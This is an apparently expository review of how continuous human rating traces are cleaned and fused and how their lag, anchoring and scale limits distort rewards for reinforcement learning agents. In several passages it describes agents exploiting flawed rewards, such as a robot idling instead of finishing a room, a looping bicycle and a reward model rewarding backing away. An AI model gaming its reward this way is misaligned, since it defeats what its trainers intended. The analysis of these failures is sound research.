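These conditions determine which excerpts are close together but not which end of the scale is the violent one, so the researchers flip the scale if $r$ is at the top. Finally, they set each flat stretch of the film to its excerpt's value and join the stretches with straight lines.

Suppose three stretches, at 0–20, 30–50 and 60–80 seconds, have average ratings of 20, 90 and 70, and the comparisons give them values of .1, .5 and .8. The rebuilt signal stays at .1 until second 20, rises to .5 by second 30, and rises again to .8 between seconds 50 and 60, even though the raters turned their dials down during those last ten seconds. The method relies on raters being right about direction, but it uses their ups and downs only to pick raters and find the flat parts. When the comparisons contradict the direction of a change, the rebuilt signal follows the comparisons.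 It can also miss a brief peak. If the votes go straight from rising to falling, there is no flat part at the top, and the line runs directly from the stretch before the peak to the stretch after it.

The method also depends on flat stretches reflecting a steady experience, but the vote can't distinguish this from a rater forgetting to move the dial. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025) used a similar vote on direction over three-second windows of gameplay, and discarded the windows with no change because they were too noisy to predict. A majority vote also overrules an active rater who departs from the majority, but Pinitas suggests that for an abstract quality like engagement, researchers should treat such a rater as possibly better informed.

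In their slides for *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing* (2020), Booth and Narayanan report testing the voting step on the green-screen videos. Their table gives the correlation with the true colour for the voting step, the plain average, and their earlier correction method, which was applied after averaging.

| Method | Video with constant stretches | Video that always changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average after time alignment | .90 | .96 |
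| Vote on direction, then correct | .96 | .96 |
| Average, then correct | .97 | .99 |

Voting was no better than averaging on the second video, which had no truly constant parts to correct. Booth and Narayanan prefer voting because it never relies on the raters' numbers, but the older version was at least as accurate on both videos.

### The film-violence test

To test the whole method outside the laboratory, Booth and Narayanan applied it to violence in films. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews films for parents, rates violence from 1 to 5. The researchers took the shortest suitable film at each level from the top-grossing films of 2018 and 2019. These were, from least to most violent, *The Hustle*, *Good Boys*, *The Peanut Butter Falcon*, *The Possession of Hannah Grace* and *Rambo: Last Blood*.

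The researchers cut each film into clips of about ten minutes, ending at scene changes. Ten online workers rated each clip with arrow keys for a dollar apiece, after practicing as much as they wanted. The flat stretches of the ratings became 327 excerpts, which made 53,301 possible pairs. A second set of workers compared pairs in batches of 5,000, and the researchers stopped after about 20,000 comparisons, when another batch hardly changed the signal.

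The researchers reduced each film's signal to a single number and compared it with the film's published rating. When that number was the signal's highest point, the rank correlation was .95 for their method and .15 for a plain average of the same selected and aligned traces. Their method also did better when they used the mean, median, minimum or sum.

Five films have 120 possible orders. Five of those, the correct order and the four that swap two neighbouring films, give a rank correlation of .9 or more, so a method that ordered the films at random would do that well about 4% of the time. A ranking that ties two pairs of films and makes no other mistake scores .95. The result is encouraging, but replacing one film could change it a lot.

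Workers tended to push the violence rating close to the top at some point in every film, even the mild ones, although the instructions reserved the top for extreme violence. This may be another reason the plain average did badly, since the peaks can't rank the films if they are all near the maximum. Booth and Narayanan suggest that training the raters might have helped.

The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. Each worker using the arrow keys saw a single clip with nothing to compare it to, while the workers who compared excerpts could see a scene from *Rambo* next to one from *The Hustle*. The 20,000 direct comparisons might have been enough to rank five films without any traces, but the researchers did not test this. The jump from .15 to .95 is therefore good evidence for comparing excerpts across films, but much weaker evidence that selecting raters, cutting traces and voting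 on direction helped.

The test also did not check whether the signal was accurate from moment to moment within a film, which is what matters for a program that learns from each moment. The published ratings give one number per film, so a rebuilt signal could put the violence in the wrong scenes and still match them. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that raters agreed poorly on some clips, with agreement below zero on a few measures.

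Making the comparisons takes the most work. If the excerpts averaged 20 seconds, 20,000 comparisons for five films would take about 220 hours of viewing. Booth and Narayanan think the work required may be prohibitive on a larger scale. Researchers also can't compare the rebuilt values with those from another set of films unless both sets include some clips of known violence.

### Labels that fit the stimulus too well

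Some methods for fusing traces use the recording as well as the raters' traces. They look for a signal that matches both the traces and features a computer can measure, such as facial expressions or the pitch of a voice. Booth and Narayanan advise against these methods for studying what people perceive, because they can produce labels that are easy to predict but wrong.

Suppose people rate how hurtful a conversation is, and their ratings are uncorrelated with the pitch of the speaker's voice. If a researcher puts the ratings and the pitch on the same scale and averages them, the fused label correlates at .71 with the pitch. A program that uses only the pitch can then predict the label equally well, which looks like success even though the program has no information about what the raters reported. The ratings account for only half of the fused label's variation.

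Real features are usually somewhat related to the feeling, so the damage is smaller than in this example. It is largest for qualities that the features capture badly, such as Booth and Narayanan's example of stress measured from bodily signals. The error is also hard to catch, because the usual check is whether a program can predict the labels. Testing against ratings left out of the fusion would expose it.

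### Signals built only from comparisons

Mundnich and colleagues rebuilt the green-screen signal using only workers' triplet comparisons of still frames, so the signal had no response lag to correct and kept its sharp changes.

Each worker answers different questions, and the researchers fuse the answers simply by pooling them. The program assumes that a worker is more likely to answer correctly when the two distances differ a lot, and it finds the signal that makes the pooled answers most likely. The share of answers that contradict the finished signal measures disagreement, but it isn't the same as the share of wrong answers. In the video that never stopped changing, 18% of the answers were wrong but only 13% contradicted the signal, because the program had fitted some of the mistakes.

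The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of moments, so asking about all of them is impractical for a long recording. In theory, the number of answers needed grows much more slowly, in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ moments. Mundnich and colleagues used 15 times $n \log n$ for one video and 31.5 times for the other. At those rates, a two-hour film with one moment per second would need between one and two million answers, or roughly $19,000 to $40,000 at their price of two cents each. Half the answers for the first video gave a signal almost as accurate as the full set did, so they could have paid less.

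*From Crowdsourced Rankings to Affective Ratings* describes 9,800 film excerpts that online workers compared in pairs for how pleasant and how exciting a feeling they caused. The comparisons produced a ranking, which doesn't show how far apart neighboring clips are and can't be used to compare them with clips in other collections.

Reference items can supply the missing scale. For *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well computer models understand emotion, people compared items in pairs, with calibration questions at the start and anchor comparisons mixed in at intervals. In a small check on items with established ratings, scores inferred from the comparisons correlated with those ratings at .90, and at .91 by rank. The check covered only how pleasant the expressed emotion was and didn't follow one recording over time.

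### Checking a fifth of the recording

Dong and Zareei reduce the human work in another way, by letting a program draft the trace and having people review parts of it. Their program predicts emotion from speech. It tends to stay too high or too low for long stretches, so a mistake that a person finds in one place reveals something about the places nearby. They write the error in each four-second window $k$ as a constant part and a drifting part:

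$$e_k = a + b_k, \qquad b_k = \varphi\, b_{k-1} + \eta_k$$

The offset $a$ lasts for the whole part of the conversation. The drift $b_k$ fades because $\varphi$ is below 1, and $\eta_k$ is fresh random error. The offset accounted for nearly half of the error variance. The drift faded to about a third of its size in 11 seconds for arousal and 21 seconds for valence. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden from occasional noisy measurements, updates its estimates of the offset and drift at every reviewed window and corrects the windows in between. If a review shows that the valence prediction is 10 points too low, and the filter attributes half of that error to offset and half to drift, it still adds about 6.8 points to the prediction 21 seconds later.

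With every fifth window reviewed, the finished trace's agreement with the raters' average rose from .47 to .58 for arousal and from .33 to .52 for valence, on a measure that also penalizes differences in level. The reviewed windows held the raters' average in both cases, so the gain came from the other 80%. Agreement of about .5 still leaves considerable error in the trace.

The researchers used existing ratings as the reviews. Each was an average of six to eight people's ratings, and the same people supplied the standard for judging the result, so some of the gain may come from learning that group's habits. When Dong and Zareei drew reviewers and judges separately from each group, the gain shrank but remained.

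Correcting only the constant offset achieved 78% to 91% of the full gain when people reviewed a fifth of the windows. A lasting bias takes few reviews to fix, because any review reveals it and it persists until the next one. A rater who always rates too low makes the same kind of error, which is another reason to play reference clips during a film. Dong and Zareei found that evenly spaced reviews worked better than random ones.

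## What each distortion does to a reward signal

Suppose a person watches an agent and holds a dial that runs from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), and the agent receives the dial's position as its reward at every step. Let $e_t$ be the rating that step $t$ would get from a rater with no lag, no anchoring and no limit to the scale. For an episode (one run of the task) of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, the return should be

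$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t e_t$$

The agent adds up the recorded ratings $y_t$ instead. Elementary algebra gives the difference in the simplest cases. An error matters for training only if it changes which behaviour has the highest return, so a trace that makes every return 4% too small does no harm.

### Constant delay

If the lag is always $k$ steps, and the dial rests at 0 until the first reaction arrives, then $y_t = e_{t-k}$ and the recorded return is

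$$\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}\gamma^t e_{t-k} \;=\; \gamma^k \sum_{s=0}^{T-1-k}\gamma^s e_s$$

A delay of $k$ steps multiplies the return by $\gamma^k$ and drops the rewards from the last $k$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of four steps, the factor is about 0.96. In a task that never ends, the delay drops no rewards and the ranking of behaviours stays the same. In a task with episodes, two behaviours can swap ranks only if their rewards in the last $k$ steps differ enough.

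The last steps of an episode are often the important ones. If a treasure hunt stops when the agent reaches the treasure, the rater turns the dial up after the last recorded step, and the success gets no reward. If the next episode starts immediately, its first steps get the reward instead. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording the dial for a few more seconds and then shifting the trace back in time.

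Heavier discounting reduces the value of late ratings much more. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the same lag, the ratings count for a sixteenth of their proper value, which matters if the agent also receives a game's own undelayed reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only the current step's reward, so a late rating of that step never counts.

Delay also does more damage when researchers fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward a person would give to a piece of behaviour. Suppose a robot presses a switch, which deserves a reward of 1, and always backs away two steps later. If the ratings lag by two steps, the model learns that backing away is worth 1. An agent trained on the model could then earn reward by backing away without touching the switch, which a live rater would never reward.

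If the lag varies, the model may learn to ignore the reward. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) describes this problem for rare rewards whose timing is hard to predict. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 10. A model that predicts it at step 11 is wrong by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2, while a model that never predicts a reward has a total squared error of 1. Lee and colleagues spread each reward over neighbouring steps, which improved learning in several tasks with rare rewards. *SLOPE* (2026) reports no significant gain from such smoothing in complex robot tasks.

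### Anchoring

Anchoring spreads ratings over time too, but only forwards. In the weighted average $y_t = (1-a)\,e_t + a\,y_{t-1}$, with the dial starting at 0 and no discounting, the recorded return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(1-a^{T-t}\right)e_t$$

With $a = 0.8$, a step adds 0.2 of its value to the dial immediately, 0.16 at the next step, 0.128 at the one after, and so on. An early step contributes nearly its full value in total, but a late one contributes less because fewer steps follow it.

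| Position in the episode | Share of its value that counts |
|---|---|
| Last step | .20 |
| Second from last | .36 |
| Fifth from last | .67 |
| Tenth from last | .89 |
| Twentieth from last | .99 |

An agent that does something worth 1 early in a long episode gets more reward than one that does something worth 3 on the last step, which counts for only 0.6. If the rater doesn't return the dial to neutral, the next episode's total includes the missing 2.4, whatever the agent does in it.

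When a task never ends and the agent discounts the future, anchoring multiplies every return by $(1-a)/(1-a\gamma)$, about 0.96 for $a = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards averaged with earlier ones, provided the agent's state includes its whole history. Their proof does not cover the end of an episode, where the shares in the table fall.

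### Distortions that reverse a ranking

In these simple models of lag and anchoring, each step adds a fixed share of its own value to the total. With thresholds, hysteresis and the ends of the scale, that share depends on the size of the value or on what came before it. The table gives an example of each over ten steps, with the dial starting at 0.

| What the dial does | Behaviour A | Behaviour B | True totals | Recorded totals |
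|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 1 | 3 for one step, then 0 | 0.2 throughout | A 3, B 2 | A 1, B 2 |
| Moves only when at least 0.3 off | 0.2 throughout | 0.5 for three steps, then 0 | A 2, B 1.5 | A 0, B 1.5 |
| Falls at once, but rises only half of the way each step | 1 and 0 in turn | 0.4 throughout | A 5, B 4 | A 2.5, B 3.6 |

Behaviour A is better in every row, but the agent would learn B. Longer episodes don't help. In the last row, A's true reward is 0.5 per step and B's is 0.4, but the dial records 0.25 for A and almost 0.4 for B, however long the episodes are.

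Whether the last row is an error depends on the source of the hysteresis. If the rater's annoyance really lasts after each lapse, A is the worse experience and the recorded totals are closer to the truth. If the rater is just slow to turn the dial back up, the agent learns to be steady even when less steady behavior would be better.

### The same action with different rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat the task as a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. Anchoring breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent takes a step that deserves 0.5, and $a = 0.8$. If the dial was already at 0.5, the step gets 0.5. If the dial was at −0.5 after an earlier mistake, the same step gets −0.3.

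A reward model that receives only the state and the action has to average such ratings. The average depends on how often the agent had just made a mistake when the rater saw the step, so it becomes outdated as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues train a network to imitate the rater so that training can continue without the rater. They assume that each rating depends only on the state and action.

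Adding the previous dial position to the model's inputs would make an anchored rating predictable again. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) goes further and describes feedback as depending on the state of the person, the interface and the agent. A computer can easily record the dial's position but not how tired the rater is.

### How things stand, or how good the last action was

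A rater who holds a dial at 0.6 may mean that things are going fairly well, or that the agent's last move was fairly good. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, points out that treating feedback as reward assumes the rater is judging the agent's current decision. If the rater is judging the situation instead, the agent is rewarded again at every step for the same good situation.

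Suppose a robot has tidied most of a room, and the rater sets the dial to 0.6. If the robot stands still for twenty steps, it earns 12. If it picks up the last sock, it earns 1 and the episode ends, so it earns more by leaving the sock on the floor.

Only severe discounting removes this problem. A reward of $c$ per step that never stops is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) give the example of 0.5 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$, which is worth about 50. They call a loop of behaviour whose total reward is positive a positive circuit. People create such loops easily because they tend to praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave agents more positive reward than negative.

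Knox and Stone also built reward models from the feedback of 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. With no discounting, agents trained on these models all did as badly as possible. In a maze task, 86.6% of trainers created at least one positive circuit. These agents received the reward predicted by a model of the trainer's key presses, so a circuit could keep giving reward for a while after the trainer stopped pressing. A dial left at 0.6 keeps giving reward until the rater moves it.

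A misplaced neutral point has the same effect. If someone considers 65 out of 100 neutral, an ordinary step gets a reward of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. When all episodes have the same length, this adds the same amount to every return. When the agent controls the length, it can get more reward by prolonging an ordinary episode, because the reward adds up to 30 over 100 steps but only 3 over ten.

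Some tasks have rules that prevent lingering. Zhang and colleagues' treasure hunt subtracts 1 point per step, so the agent can't gain by waiting if ratings never exceed 1. Knox and Stone instead sent the agent back to the start after each success without ending the learning episode, so reaching the goal no longer cut off later rewards. With this change, agents generally did well at any discount factor below 1.

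Setting $\gamma = 0$ also removes the problem, since an agent that ignores future rewards gains nothing by waiting for them, but it makes the agent most vulnerable to lag.

### Rewarding the change

A more general solution is to reward changes in the dial's position. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewarding the current value of a measure with rewarding its improvement. If the dial goes from 0 to 0.6 and stays there for twenty steps, the agent receives 0.6 once (with no discounting) and then nothing. If the dial falls, the agent receives a negative reward equal to the drop. Without this penalty, an agent can collect reward repeatedly by going in circles. A simulated bicycle did so in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away.

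Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when such extra rewards are safe. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any number attached to state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem of potential-based shaping is that the extra reward does not change which behaviours are optimal. Klassen (2016) gives a short proof in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If $Q(s,a)$ is the best return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the extra reward changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in that state, so the best action stays the best.

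The original theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state and doesn't change over time. It covers tasks that continue forever with $\gamma$ below 1. It also covers $\gamma = 1$ if every policy eventually reaches a state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the task, any extra reward that isn't a difference in potentials may make a worse policy optimal.

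Real episodes often stop at different places, which causes a further problem. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can influence the final potential but not the starting one. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the extra reward, the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is greater than about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

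The formula also explains why anchoring costs the agent reward at the end of an episode. Rearranging the weighted average gives

$$y_t = e_t - \frac{a}{1-a}\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

Anchoring therefore adds a shaping reward whose potential is $-a/(1-a)$ times the dial's position. With $a = 0.8$ and no discounting, the agent loses four times the dial's final position over the whole episode, or 2 points if the dial ends at 0.5.

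A dial trace depends on more than the present state, because it includes the rater's lag, habits and changing standards. Later extensions of the theorem allow for this. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers potentials that depend on the states the agent has visited. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to potentials that depend on almost anything, as long as the episode ends properly and the potential does not depend on future actions. The dial position subtracted from the reward must therefore be one the computer stored before the agent acted. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a conversion method whose potential also depends on the action, and which was found to be able to change the best behaviour.

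With these precautions, distortions of the trace can't change which behaviour is best, but neither can the rater's opinion. If the game's own reward ignores whether a robot frightens the cat, a rater who turns the dial down whenever it does can't make the robot stop permanently. The ratings affect only how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent better or worse initial estimates of the value of its actions.

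If the trace is the only reward, Grześ's remedy gives the agent nothing to learn, because every behaviour earns the same total, so researchers have to keep the final dial position. Without discounting, the agent then earns the difference between the final and first positions, and it learns to leave things in a good state. That is a reasonable goal for tidying a room, but not for a massage, where what happens along the way matters. Response lag also makes the final position a few seconds out of date.

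Rewarding changes in the dial's position also makes the signal noisier from step to step. If the dial wobbles with a standard deviation of 0.05 while the situation improves by 0.01 per step, the difference between consecutive positions has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the improvement. The wobbles mostly cancel over an episode, but they still slow learning.

### Ratings as comparisons with usual behaviour

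MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people rate an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does. The formal version of this comparison is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and $V(s)$ is its expected return if it follows its policy from $s$ onward.

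They tested the idea by having online workers teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green cells. After every step, people rated the dog with a slider from −50 to 50, labelled with punishments and rewards from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog's moves followed a script. Its first two runs differed between groups, but in the third it always took a detour around the green cells. The table gives the ratings for the first step of the third run.

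| The dog's first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest allowed route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step if the dog had behaved badly before, and punished it otherwise. The slider returned to the middle before each rating, so its last position can't explain the difference, though people's memory of their earlier ratings might.

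The results fit the general idea of comparison better than they fit the advantage. For a dog that repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, but people gave that dog the lowest mean rating, perhaps because it hadn't learned anything. The difference between the second and third groups was not significant.

If ratings are advantages, adding them up as ordinary rewards can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 2 and it tries one worth 5, so the rater gives the new action a 3. Once the new action becomes usual, its rating falls to 0, and an agent that treats ratings as fixed rewards may switch to a worse action that once got a 1.

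MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), instead uses each rating directly to make the action more or less likely:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine it, $f$ is the rating, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1, any part of the rating that doesn't depend on the action cancels out on average, so a generous rater's extra 0.3 adds only noise.

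The anchored part of a rating, $a\,y_{t-1}$, cancels for the same reason, since the dial's position was set before the agent acted. Only the new part, $(1-a)$ times the advantage, affects what the agent learns on average. But this algorithm is very sensitive to lag. If a rating refers to an action four steps ago, it was settled before the current action, so on average the agent learns nothing from it. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore credit each rating to an action a fixed number of steps earlier, and can also spread the credit over the actions before that.

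*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that the two interpretations of feedback lead to different learning goals. Neither interpretation guarantees the best behaviour in general. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) reports that the original COACH doesn't necessarily reach the best behaviour, even when the feedback is an advantage, but that a modified version, E-COACH, does. The dial's position alone doesn't show whether a rater was judging the situation, the last action or the improvement, so researchers can make it easier to choose an interpretation by telling raters which of these to judge.

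## Agents trained on live human ratings

People trained agents with buttons before they used continuous scales. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and signals whenever its behaviour looks good or bad. The agent fits a reward model to these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't consider later rewards, so if the model assigns a signal to the wrong action, the agent directly learns to prefer or avoid that action.

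### Which actions a button press refers to

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, gave TAMER a neural network that could learn from screen images, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, and trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps. For each press, the program gives every recent step a weight, the assumed probability that the press was about that step:

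$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} p(u)\,du$$

Warnell and colleagues assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds from a step to the press rating it were equally likely, so each press counted equally for about 76 steps. Most of those steps had little to do with the press. But each step fell within the range of about three presses, and the effects of irrelevant presses should mostly even out over many throws.

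Nine people each played two games, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their trainers. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images for the same time, but those agents learned nothing useful, probably because TAMER's linear model was too simple for images.

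Knox and Stone had suggested a distribution of feedback delays averaging about half a second. When eight people trained agents with it, the results were worse than with a flat distribution. Warnell and colleagues think this is because trainers waited for the ball to roll and the pins to fall before rating, which put their feedback two to four seconds after the throw. Knox and Stone's distribution gives less than 1% of its weight to delays over two seconds, while the flat one gives them more than half.

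COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, assumed a much shorter delay. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained the robot using a game controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1. The program credited each press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also gave some credit to the actions before that, halving the amount about every half second further back for +1 and −1 presses and about every four minutes for +4 presses. The robot learned each of five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes.

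With TAMER, the same robot learned only three of the five behaviours and kept forgetting what it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example that shows why. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large number, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward. The model had treated the single reward as a new, lower value for staying, so driving now scored higher. The same can happen on a continuous scale when a rater gives a behaviour lower scores as it becomes routine.

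### Late feedback and missing feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used simulated trainers so that they could switch delays on and off. In an 8×8 maze, the trainer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the delayed condition, 30% of the judgements arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late.

Agents learned faster when the program added the judgements to the maze's own reward, but this advantage disappeared when the judgements were delayed by an average of only 0.8 steps. A one-step error matters in a maze because neighbouring moves often deserve opposite judgements. With a one-step delay, praise for turning towards the goal goes to the next move, which may lead away from it.

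Arakawa and colleagues then kept the two signals apart. One network learned the long-term value $Q$ of each action from the maze's reward, and the other learned to predict the trainer's judgement $H$. The agent combined them only when choosing an action, by picking the one with the highest

$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ on the trainer's feedback halves about every 7,000 steps, so the trainer guides early exploration and the maze's reward gradually takes over. The program wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, but the agent still learned well. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, agents that relied on feedback alone stopped improving, while those with both networks continued to learn. The simulated trainer always applied the same rule, so the experiment tested delayed and missing feedback but not changing standards.

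Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, handled similar delays and gaps in feedback from real people. Online workers played a card-collecting game with an agent, typing instructions and pressing a good or a bad button while the agent carried them out. The program allowed 0.2 seconds for reaction time and labelled each action positive or negative according to the presses that fell within it. This labelled 63% of the actions. Each unlabelled action then took the label of the next labelled one, up to eight steps later, with a few exceptions, which raised the share to 82%. The researchers checked the feedback on 100 instructions by hand and found about 7% of the labels wrong, both before and after this step.

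The researchers retrained the agent after each round of play. Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain came from workers learning what the agent could understand. To measure how much, the researchers ran the first agent again alongside the last one, without telling workers which they had. The first agent now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so about a fifth of the improvement came from the workers. People who rate agents on a continuous scale also learn as they go, so studies of them need a similar check.

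Suhr and Artzi also compared live feedback with demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the agent's part themselves. Agents that started from less than half as many demonstrations and then learned from feedback became as accurate as agents trained only on demonstrations. When the researchers discarded negative feedback, accuracy in the fourth round was 76.8% instead of 81.0%. This is good evidence that live judgements can train agents about as well as demonstrations, but the judgements were button presses about short, separate actions.

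### The delays that researchers assume

The assumed delays differ by a factor of ten or more:

| Study | Task and device | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan and colleagues | wheeled robot, buttons | 0.2 seconds, with some credit to earlier actions |
| Suhr and Artzi | card game, buttons | 0.2 seconds |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) | version of COACH with a deep network, three feedback values | one step, just over 1 second |
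| Zhang and colleagues | treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, mouse on a scale | 1 second |
| Zhang and colleagues | bowling, mouse on a scale | 2 seconds |
| Warnell and colleagues | bowling, buttons | 0.2 to 4 seconds, all equally likely |

MacGlashan and colleagues put human reaction time in such tasks at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so their own delay setting is at the bottom of the range. Most of the delays in the table are shorter than the two to four seconds typical of emotion ratings, plausibly because seeing that a robot has turned the wrong way takes less time than deciding how a conversation makes someone feel. The bowling delays are longer because the result comes later.

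Each setting also depends on the trainers. The paper that adapted COACH to a deep network describes the delay as specific to the trainer and the task, and the delay that worked there was about five times as long as in the original. Apart from the bowling test with two distributions, there is little evidence from real trainers on how much a wrong setting harms learning.

### Fifty untrained raters and a mouse

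Zhang and colleagues replaced rating buttons with a continuous scale in GUIDE. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the games or the algorithms, and asked them only to judge how well the agent was doing. Each person rated the agent by hovering a mouse over the scale while it learned to bowl, find treasure in a maze, and catch an opponent in a similar maze. In the maze games, the agent saw only the parts of the maze it had already explored.

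The program shifted the ratings earlier by 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the other games. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays from trials in which they gave the ratings themselves. The program then added each rating to the game's own reward, and a standard learning algorithm trained on the sum. People rated for up to ten minutes per game, after which a network that had learned to imitate their ratings replaced them for another ten minutes.

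In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the other two games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human ratings, and up to 50% higher than that of an updated version of Deep TAMER. GUIDE also reached the plain algorithm's final level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 raters, its lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 percentage points. Some of the gain seems to come from better exploration. After two minutes of ratings, GUIDE's agents uncovered more of the maze in the same number of steps, although the plain algorithm later caught up.

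The comparison with the plain algorithm is good evidence that ratings from untrained people help when the game itself gives little guidance. The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't show that a continuous scale is better than buttons, because the Deep TAMER agents learned from people's feedback without the game's reward and considered only the next reaction, while GUIDE's agents planned ahead. A cleaner test would round the 50 people's ratings to good, neutral or bad and train otherwise identical agents on the original and rounded ratings.

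Before rating, everyone took six short tests of abilities such as reaction speed and mental rotation. People with higher scores trained better agents, and the two tests that involved turning and fitting shapes predicted this best. In hide-and-seek, people with faster reflexes also trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues think this is because their ratings lined up more closely with the actions they were judging. If so, using the same delay for all 50 people matched some ratings to the wrong actions. The researchers could have used the reflex test to set individual delays, but it only timed how quickly people clicked when a screen turned green, which leaves out the time needed to judge an agent.

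### The same ratings as comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the ratings that these 50 people had already given. Each person had rated bowling for five minutes and each of the other games for ten. It aims to build a better reward model for use after the person has left.

To find similar moments, the researchers used an image-recognition network to turn each short clip (three consecutive images) into a list of numbers, and a second program to place the clips on a flat map with similar ones close together. On most raters' maps, neighbouring clips had very different ratings, though the pattern was less clear for bowling. They then took eight clips per game from one rater and found the closest match for each from at least 100 steps away in the session. The matched clips looked nearly identical, but their ratings were far apart.

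GUIDE's imitation network assumes that a given situation and action always get the same rating, so it can't learn much from inconsistent ratings. *Pref-GUIDE* compares ratings only with others from the same short stretch. Each stretch has ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and the program compares every pair of clips in it. It records a preference for the clip with the higher rating, unless the gap is less than 5% of the rating range, in which case it records no preference. The stretch then moves along by one rating. Ten minutes of rating give about 1,200 ratings and nearly 11,000 different pairs.

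A reward model $r$ learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer clip $A$ to clip $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

In the voting version, the researchers train one model for each of the 50 people. All 50 models then judge every pair, including pairs from other people's sessions. If 30 models prefer $A$, 10 prefer $B$ and 10 have no preference, the pair gets a label of 0.7, and the final model learns to score $A$ about 0.85 higher than $B$.

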